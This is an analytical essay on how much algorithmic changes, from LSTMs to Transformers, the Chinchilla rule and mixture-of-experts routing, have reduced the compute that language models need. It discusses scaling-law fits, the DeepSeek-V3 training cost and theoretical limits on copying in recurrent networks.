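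Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence three years later. Their Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, over two points more than the best earlier systems, with a fraction of the training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French with 61 times less compute. The older system had no attention, so the factor of 61 includes the benefits of adding attention and dropping recurrence, as well as three years of other improvements.

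Better training also improved recurrent networks. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used automatic tuning on ordinary LSTMs and found that they beat newer recurrent designs that had seemed superior. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied training techniques that had arrived with the Transformer to a recurrent translation system, which then outscored the Transformer on both English-to-German and English-to-French. *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) swapped components one at a time and found that recurrent networks came close to the Transformer's quality when they borrowed its parts other than self-attention. Self-attention mattered more in the encoder, which reads the source, than in the decoder, which writes the translation.

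Most of the Transformer's lead in translation quality disappeared when it was compared with a fair baseline. The 2014 gain remained, because the recurrent systems in these re-tests still used attention to the source sentence. But most sentences are short, and neither re-test compared the architectures across a wide range of compute, so they could have missed an advantage that grows with scale.

### How a gain can grow with compute

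The part of the loss above its floor is called the reducible loss. Suppose it falls with training compute as $A\,C^{-a}$ for an old method and as $B\,C^{-b}$ for a new one. The new method matches the old one's result at compute C when it uses compute C′ such that

$$A\,C^{-a} = B\,C'^{-b}$$

Solving for C′ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

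If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain keeps rising with compute, while both loss curves stay smooth. For example, if *b* were twice *a*, the gain would grow as the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute would make it ten times larger.

This formula starts from the old method's budget. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget, which makes the exponent *b*/*a* − 1. In the same example, the gain would then grow in proportion to compute.

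### LSTMs and Transformers on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents by training both architectures from scratch on the same web text, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. Their Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both a modern kind of Transformer and an early kind, in which they reversed four improvements made after 2017.

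In the 2026 revision of the study, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. These small differences in exponent lead to large differences in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

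The table extends the published fits for the LSTM and the early Transformer. The losses include a floor of 1.9, and the gain is measured from the Transformer's budget. The largest models in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last three rows are extrapolations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Early Transformer loss | Difference in loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
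| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.72 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.20 | 0.6 | 29 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.77 | 0.6 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.6 | 280 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.73 | 0.5 | 1,300 |

Measured in compute, the gain rises almost a hundredfold, but the difference in loss between the two architectures hardly changes. This is because both curves flatten as compute grows, so the same improvement in loss takes more and more compute.

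Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer gave a gain of about 77 at the compute of a leading model in 2017. This fits the table, since their trend for leading models implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that year. For 2023, when the trend reaches about 10²² FLOP, they estimate a gain of 352, far below the 1,300 in the table.

The reason is a second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for a larger model and relatively little for more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase both at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that an early Transformer would have followed the older advice, which wastes more compute as the compute budget grows. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule makes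 almost no difference at 2017 compute levels, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 at 2023 levels and nearly 10 at 2025 levels.

Multiplied together, the improvements in the study give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM in 2023. The factors are 352 for the early Transformer, about 3.5 for the Chinchilla rule, 1.3 for later components, and 2 for mixture-of-experts routing, a figure the team took from other studies. The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

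### Small gains from later components

Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing the LSTM gave a much larger gain than any of the later components they tested. They removed each component from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed. It needed 1.44 times as much without a newer way to signal word order, and 1.17 times as much without a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside the feed-forward layer. Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through the network, and moving it to before each attention or feed-forward operation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for changing the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

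The components' combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Four improvements distinguish the modern Transformer from the early one. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33 using fitted curves, or 2.7 using individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the car it was built for, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved. They also noticed that papers introducing a new component usually report a larger gain for it than later comparisons do.

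These gains also hardly changed with scale. But the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, differ slightly, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference would double the modern Transformer's advantage. Treating the advantage as constant is reasonable given experiments this small, but they can't rule out slow growth.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found a larger but still modest gain from architecture and training methods. They combined published model recipes and public training data from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OLMo-2 in 2025, better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better data cut it by a factor of 12. All these recipes used Transformers, so the factor of 3.7 shows how little refinements to the architecture added at this scale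 once the Transformer was in place.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that the refinements were unimportant. Many of them stabilize training in very large networks or reduce those networks' memory use, and small models don't have those problems. A component that makes a large training run possible would have a compute-equivalent gain near 1 in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

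Before these experiments, the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress came from historical records. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or news text. They fitted a scaling curve in which the model's publication date Y reduces the loss along with the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

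Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the two exponential terms make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and more data. From this fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They got their figure of 22,000 by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023.

They called this a naive extrapolation and noted that no gain in their data was even half that size. Compounding also makes the total extremely sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, while 7.5 months gives 22,000. The ends of the interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million.

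The equation assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the date and not on the size of the model, so a 2023 method would reduce the compute needed by the same factor in a tiny model as in a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues reject this assumption. In their account, most of the progress came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and developers gained more from them each year because they kept adding compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates the difference with figures from the first version of the study. The total gain was 21,400-fold by 2025, but it would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

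The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts models with increasing compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution directly, and got a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This may seem to contradict the gains of 77 and 352. However, their test let the Transformer reduce the predicted loss only by a constant percentage, which came out at 4.6%, so the estimated gain could hardly change with compute. It was 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. They also tried versions of the model in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well. The historical data simply couldn't distinguish a constant gain from a growing one. (Gundlach and colleagues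 attribute an estimate of 60 for the Transformer to this study. That seems to be the translation result by Hernandez and Brown, which the study only quotes.)

The totals of 3,360 and 22,000 differ by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain the gap, since the historical estimate can't separate better training text from better algorithms, but the uncertainty described above is so wide that the gap may not need an explanation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes another problem with the historical estimate, much of which was produced at the same institute. The estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If those with the best methods also used the most compute, the fit would attribute some of the effect to the wrong cause, and one critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

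### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters to a compute budget 100,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold gap at the lower loss threshold seems to require extrapolation for the LSTM. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that threshold, roughly eight times what the largest LSTM tested would have used.

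Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they made the difference 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't fix the loss at any measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The assumed floor for the loss mattered much less. In every variant, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the progress, so the ranking of the causes is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

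The curves fit the measured points very closely, and statistical error in the exponents is tiny. A more serious concern is that the LSTM may not have been as good as it could have been. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate themselves but took most of the LSTM's settings from Melis and colleagues, who had chosen them for smaller data sets. One of these settings, dropout, was badly wrong. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which helps when data are scarce, but removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size would require about eight times the compute, as much as the whole gap at the higher loss threshold. Gundlach and colleagues corrected this setting, but another bad one could still be inflating the gap.

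A uniform handicap would shift the LSTM's loss curve upwards without changing its slope. To explain the growing gap, the handicap would have to get worse with size, and the shape of the networks could have had that effect. The Transformers went from two layers to sixteen as they became wider, while the LSTMs always had one layer. Most of the LSTM's parameters were in the table that stores a vector for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, this table took up about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for processing the text. The largest Transformer had more than half of its 29 million parameters available for that.

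The two-layer LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tried did worse than single-layer ones at every size and improved more slowly. This supports their choice of a single-layer model as the 2017 LSTM baseline, but other recurrent networks might still make good use of depth.

The length of the text could bias the result in either direction. Training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, so it had little chance to learn longer connections, while the Transformer could use up to 128 tokens. But 128 tokens is only about a long paragraph, and Ho and colleagues, citing Kaplan and colleagues, note that the Transformer's advantage may be larger in tests with more than 1,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used 1,024 tokens for most runs. The gap measured on short sequences could therefore understate the Transformer's advantage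 on the longer documents people now give language models.

Other studies give mixed support for a difference in slope. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that the loss of Transformers fell more steeply than that of LSTMs on speech. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) measured gains of 1.7 each for two later components, and suspected that the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, by contrast, depended on scale. But Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that Transformers and a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer parts improved at similar rates with more data. This doesn't directly contradict the other findings, because the hybrid still contains attention and improvement with data is not the same as improvement with compute. It does suggest that having some recurrence in a network doesn't by itself make the curve flatter.

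### Recurrent networks after 2018

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out recurrent networks developed after 2018, such as xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares xLSTM with the Transformer at equal compute, using the best model size for each budget, and finds that xLSTM performs better.

The explanation it offers depends on the cost of attention per token, which rises with the length of the text. The operation counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* show how quickly. Per token, a Transformer needs about

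$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

multiply-and-add operations, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the text and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the network. The number of parameters N, without the vocabulary table, is about $12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{model}}^2$. The second term is therefore $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ times as large as the first. In a network with a width of 1,024, attending to earlier tokens adds about 8% to the computation when the text has 1,024 tokens, and 133% when it has 16,384.

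A recurrent network uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text is, so with the same compute budget and a similar number of training tokens, it can have more parameters than a Transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports that the best xLSTM for a given compute budget was larger than the best Transformer and was trained on about as many tokens. When performance was plotted against model size, both kinds of model fell close to a single line. They performed about equally well at the same size, and xLSTM did better at equal compute because it could have more parameters.

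If the result holds up, the flat curve in the earlier experiments comes from the 2017 LSTM design, not from recurrence in general. The comparison with that LSTM can't show how much of the steeper slope came from self-attention and how much from the Transformer's other parts. Chen and Domhan reached a similar view of the translation results in 2018. Even at equal average loss, the two designs can differ on some tasks, because a recurrent network's fixed-size state limits how much of a text it can recall exactly.

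### A steeper curve without a jump

Neither architecture's curve has a threshold. The Transformer was already several times more efficient at the smallest scale where Gundlach and colleagues compared the two. Wei, Tay and colleagues call a technique emergent only if it brings no benefit until the model is large enough, so the Transformer doesn't qualify. Ho and colleagues, however, mention evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. The two curves would then cross, but because both are smooth, the crossing would not be a jump.

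A developer who switches from one curve to the other sees a jump. On the fits in the table, replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer lowers the loss by 0.5 to 0.6, which multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 1.7 to 1.8. The switch also reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss, by a factor of 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and, if the extrapolation holds, by a factor of 1,300 at 10²². Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would be obviously better than an LSTM at 2026 levels of compute. The effect of a method like this will seem more sudden if people discover it later.

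In practice, the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers came together with larger models. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of models among its causes, averaging over the orders in which the causes could have been added. Between an LSTM from 2016 and a Transformer from 2018, about 79% of the improvement came from having more parameters and 21% from using parameters and data more efficiently. They also tested whether algorithmic progress had sped up. It looked clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but there was little difference when they put the dividing line in 2016 or in any of the three years after 2017, so they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

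The 79% can't be credited to scale alone, because the Transformer's parallel processing made larger models easier to train. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their estimate may be too low. A comparison at equal compute can't measure this advantage, because it gives the LSTM an amount of compute that developers in 2017 would have had trouble using to train it.

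## Mixture-of-experts models against dense models

Researchers can match a mixture-of-experts model with a dense baseline by active parameters, total parameters, training compute or memory. Estimates of how much routing helps vary widely, largely because of that choice.

### The first large claims

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues compared their mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs on a benchmark of about 830 million words of news. They kept computation at roughly 8 million operations per word and varied the number of experts. A model with four always-active experts did about as well as ordinary networks with the same computation. With 4,096 experts, perplexity was 24% lower, a drop in loss of about 0.27.

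The best published LSTM on this benchmark had 151 million parameters, not counting its input and output layers. A mixture-of-experts model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly outperformed it after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation. GPU time fell less, to about 13% (15 hours on 16 GPUs instead of 59 hours on 32), partly because the GPUs did fewer operations per second when training the mixture-of-experts model.

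Shazeer and colleagues then trained models on 100 billion words of news, with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. Perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39% lower than that of an LSTM with the same computation, then rose at 131,072. Adding experts helped more with 100 billion words of training data than with 10 billion.

Four years later, in *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) applied the idea to the Transformer and simplified it. Their router sends each token to a single expert, although the 2017 team had thought a router needed at least two to compare. They compared their models with T5, Google's family of dense Transformers. They reported that their models pre-trained up to seven times faster than T5-Base with the same compute per token, and that models of up to a trillion parameters trained four times faster than T5-XXL, the largest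 T5.

Routing also made training unstable. When Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 32-bit ones, its loss diverged. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router stabilized training and kept the speed. The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, so practical obstacles like this one may explain why its spread through large language models looked sudden.

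### One model, several verdicts

In the Switch Transformer experiments, one model wins or loses depending on what the comparison holds equal. The three models below ran on the same hardware and learned to fill in missing words. A lower loss is better.

| Model | Loss after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach a loss of 1.50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5-Base, dense | 1.731 | 1,600 | not reached |
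| T5-Large, dense | 1.550 | 470 | 131.1 |
| Switch-Base, 128 experts | 1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |

Switch-Base uses the same compute per token as T5-Base, and after the same number of steps its loss is 0.17 lower, a clear improvement at equal compute and data. Its loss is slightly higher than T5-Large's at equal data, but it processes examples twice as fast and reaches a loss of 1.50 in less than half the time. A comparison at equal memory would require a dense model much larger than either T5 model, because Switch-Base stores 128 experts in every second feed-forward layer.

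Models that use the same compute per token can run at different speeds. T5-Base processes 1.6 times as many examples per second as Switch-Base, which has to send tokens between devices to reach the right expert.

The speed-up was up to sevenfold over T5-Base but only about twofold over T5-Large. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that T5-Base was a weak baseline. It was too small to make good use of so much training, and a larger dense model would have used the same compute better.

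### Scaling laws with experts

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, found that routing improved performance at every model size they tried. They described the loss with a formula that includes both the number of active parameters *N* and the number of experts:

$$L(N,\hat{E}) = a\,\hat{E}^{\delta}\,N^{\alpha+\gamma\ln\hat{E}}$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is an adjusted number of experts that rises with the real number and then levels off, so that adding experts to a model that already has very many brings little. The other letters are fitted constants. Taking logarithms separates the effect of the experts from the rest:

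$$\ln L = \ln a + \alpha\ln N + (\delta + \gamma\ln N)\ln\hat{E}$$

If δ is negative and γ positive, experts lower the loss, but the benefit shrinks as *N* grows and disappears at $N = e^{-\delta/\gamma}$. With invented values of −0.12 for δ and 0.005 for γ, an $\hat{E}$ of 64 lowers the loss by about 7% at one billion active parameters, by 2% at ten billion, and not at all at about 26 billion.

Clark and colleagues concluded that routing is more efficient only up to a certain model size. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter, and a model short of data benefits less from extra parameters. A 2024 study by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues also varied the amount of text and the size of the individual experts. It found that, at a fixed model size, the benefit of routing grew with the amount of training.

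Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, combined the two findings in one formula for dense and mixture-of-experts models:

$$L = P\,N^{-p} + Q\,D^{-q} + c$$

The first term is the loss due to limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data *D*, and *c* is the floor. As in Clark and colleagues' formula, the number of experts affects both the coefficients and the exponents. *P* and *Q* are proportional to powers of $\hat{E}$, while *p* and *q* change linearly with its logarithm. When the number of experts is fixed, all four are constants and the formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law for dense models. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted it to more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters.

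According to this law, adding experts always lowers the loss for a given amount of training compute, provided the developer also reduces the number of active parameters and trains on more tokens. With 10²² FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

Ludziejewski and colleagues give the example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, which means a mixture-of-experts model needs only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the best dense model, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. The gain rises with compute and with the number of experts, so it is scale-dependent in the same sense as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and the scaling law contains no break.

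A memory limit can reverse the result. The table gives the best number of experts under Ludziejewski and colleagues' law when the model and its working memory must fit on particular hardware. One expert means a dense model.

| Compute budget (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

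A dense model is the better choice when compute is plentiful and memory is scarce, because a mixture of experts leaves most of its parameters idle on every token. With less compute or more memory, the mixture of experts is better. It can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute, because it uses less compute per token and can therefore train on more tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one and, after training, used 36% and 61% less compute per token, respectively.

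Tian and colleagues (2025) relate the gain to the share of experts that are active, the size of each expert and the compute budget. They report that a model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion when both were trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. This gain is far larger than 1.7, but the size of the dense model was again fixed in advance. A smaller dense model trained for longer might have reached the same quality with less compute than the 6.1-billion one.

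### Equal resources and the twofold estimate

Li and colleagues (2025) set the strictest condition, comparing models with equal total parameters, training compute and data. These are hard to match all at once because training compute is proportional to active parameters times tokens, so a model with fewer active parameters has to process more tokens to use the same compute. Li and colleagues therefore trained on the same text more than once. They conclude that a mixture of experts can beat a dense model under these conditions if the proportion of active parameters is in the right range.

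Gundlach and colleagues summarise the same study less favourably, saying that mixture-of-experts models approach the performance of dense models that use roughly twice the compute. It is one of several studies they use to estimate that the training gain from routing is at most twofold. Of the others, a 2021 study of image models found a gain of slightly less than twofold, and a 2024 comparison at equal compute suggested substantially less. A third study reported a larger gain but did not control for compute. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2 is about a twelfth of their 3,360-fold total.

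A twofold gain is a reasonable summary of comparisons with a good dense baseline, and it fits both the T5-Large result and the 40% saving. Treating the gain as constant is harder to justify, because Ludziejewski and colleagues find that it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues mention that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale, but exclude them because they date from after 2023.

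### Knowledge gains more than reasoning

Average loss may not show which abilities improve. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that extra experts help a model memorize far more than they help it reason, and support this with four theorems and several experiments.

Their reasoning problem gives the model the connections in a network of points and asks whether a path of two steps leads from a fixed start to a fixed end. For a Transformer with one layer, they prove that solving it requires

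$$mH \ge c\,\frac{|V|}{\log N}$$

where *m* is the width of the model, *H* the number of attention heads, |*V*| the number of points, *N* the length of the input and *c* a constant. The number of experts does not appear. Attention has to pack everything about the neighbours of both points into *mH* numbers of limited precision, and the experts receive only those numbers. No expert can recover information that attention has already lost.

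A dense model of the same width has the same limit. The difference appears when the two models have equal total parameters, because the dense model uses them for width and the mixture-of-experts model uses them for more experts. A 64-expert model of width 128 has about as many parameters as a dense model of width 1,024. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a dense model whose width equals the number of points can solve the problem. Their proof covers one layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

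For memorization, by contrast, a mixture-of-experts model can need far fewer active parameters than a dense one. Suppose a model has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* random sequences. A router can split the sequences among *K* experts, so that each memorizes only about *n*/*K* of them. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes *n*/*K* + *Km* active parameters, where *m* is the model's width, while a dense model needs *n*. With a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the mixture-of-experts model needs 20,000 active parameters and the dense model needs a million. Both have about a million parameters in total.

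The experiments agree with the theorems. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on phone books with 100,000 to 3 million invented names and recorded the largest phone book each model could recite with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on total parameters, and a mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. Performance at finding the shortest path in networks of 50 points depended mostly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

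Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about facts, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison favors the dense models, which use far more compute per token. When they compared models with equal loss instead, the mixture-of-experts models were better on facts and about equal on reasoning.

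Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a stronger effect. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept lowering training loss and raising scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, rose up to a certain number of experts and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better at mathematics.

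The decline also appears in the loss on the correct answers, so the scoring rule can't explain it. Tests of program writing showed a similar pattern. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that beyond this size, each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason well, though it can still store facts. The best number of experts might therefore be higher with more training text.

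After training, reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised scores, as did sampling 128 answers to each question and taking the most common one, but neither method removed the decline in mathematical performance in models with too many experts. A developer who chose the number of experts by training loss alone could therefore end up with a model that is worse at mathematics.

Jelassi and colleagues saw no difference in reasoning between models with equal loss, while Nakamura's study found one. The two studies also differ on what counts as reasoning. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, is a reasoning task in Jelassi's study and a memorization task in Nakamura's. Both studies found evidence that routing helps most with stored facts, but its effect on reasoning seems to depend on the amount of data and the task.

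### No threshold from routing

None of these studies reports a model size, a number of experts or an amount of training at which routing suddenly begins to help. Clark and colleagues saw a benefit at every size, and Fedus and colleagues saw one with as few as two experts. Routing, like the Transformer, therefore does not meet Wei, Tay and colleagues' definition of an emergent technique.

In some of the studies, the benefit of adding experts does run out as another resource becomes scarce. Quality fell at 131,072 experts in a 2017 study, mathematics scores decline past a certain number of experts, and the best choice under a memory limit switches from routed to dense models. The minimum width in Jelassi and colleagues' theorem is a true threshold, but adding experts does not get a model across it.

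Theory gives a little more support for smooth gains. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's expected error. The limit falls as active parameters increase, at the same rate as for a dense network, but routing adds a term proportional to *k* ln(*eM*/*k*), where *M* is the number of experts and *k* the number active. Going from 64 experts to 128 with two active raises the logarithm only from 4.5 to 5.2. The limit is a worst-case guarantee under simplifying assumptions, so it can't rule out abrupt changes in real models.

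### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has the strongest reputation of any mixture-of-experts model as a leap in capability. Much of the attention came a month later with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only active parameters.

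A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute as V3 to train on the same text. That figure overstates the gain from routing, because a much smaller dense model could probably have matched V3. If the twofold estimate holds at this scale, a well-chosen dense model would have needed about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek made several other changes at the same time. V3 stores its attention keys and values in compressed form, which saves memory. During training it also predicted one token further ahead and did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it partly on reasoning examples from an R1 model. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" compares models trained with and without the extra prediction, and with and without a new method of balancing the experts. It includes no dense model trained with the same compute and data, so it can't show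 how much of V3's quality came from routing.

The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is an estimated rental price for the GPU time used in V3's own training. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, according to the technical report. Whether even this figure broke with the trend depends on the comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much as V3, and V3 matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. If routing accounted for a factor of two, then data, other methods and any inefficiency in Llama's training would have to account for the remaining factor of almost six. Ho and colleagues' trend, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, would account for a factor of only 1.5 over five months.

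Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's cost fit the existing trend. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given ability usually falls about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was somewhat weaker than the leading American models, so he considered a cost about eight times lower than theirs normal. Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion and gave no exact cost. But his fourfold rate is within the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, and a comparison with Llama alone is weak evidence that V3 was a jump, since other developers may have been more efficient without publishing their compute.

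## What proofs say about attention and written reasoning steps

The comparisons so far depend on which models people trained and how well they trained them, but a proof can cover every setting of a network's parameters. If no setting lets a certain kind of network do a task, then better data, better tuning or a more lenient metric won't help. The minimum width for one-layer mixture-of-experts models is a limit of this kind.

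A trained model may fail long before it reaches a proven limit, because training didn't produce the right parameters. For the same reason, a proof that some setting of the parameters can do a task doesn't show that any trained network will.

### Copying from a fixed-size memory

A recurrent network carries a state of fixed size, say *b* bits, which can take 2ᵇ different values. Once the network has read a text, everything it writes depends only on that state, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two of them lead to the same state, and the network can't copy both correctly. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits, so a state of 8,192 bits can hold at most 512 arbitrary tokens.

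Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this count into a limit on accuracy. If a text consists of *L* tokens drawn at random from *D* possible ones, then

$$\text{probability of a perfect copy} \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

In the example, the highest possible accuracy is 100% for 512 tokens and 1 in 65,536 for 513. The formula includes neither the number of parameters nor the amount of computation per token.

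Partial credit would make this sudden drop gradual, since a network that stored only the first 512 tokens of a 1,024-token text could still get half of them right. But the limit would remain, because the network still couldn't get full marks on any metric that reserves them for a perfect copy.

Transformers avoid this limit because they keep a key and a value for every token, so their memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies in the same way as an induction head, but searches for the last *n* tokens instead of one. It can fail only if the same *n* tokens occur twice, which has a probability below *L*²/*D*ⁿ for a random text of *L* tokens drawn from *D* possible tokens. For 1,000 random letters, this bound is about 8% when *n* is 5 and 0.0005% when *n* is 8.

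### Copying in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained networks to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Their Transformers and Mamba, a recent recurrent design, had about 160 million parameters each. The largest LSTM they managed to train had 40 million. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, while the LSTM never learned to copy 300 letters.

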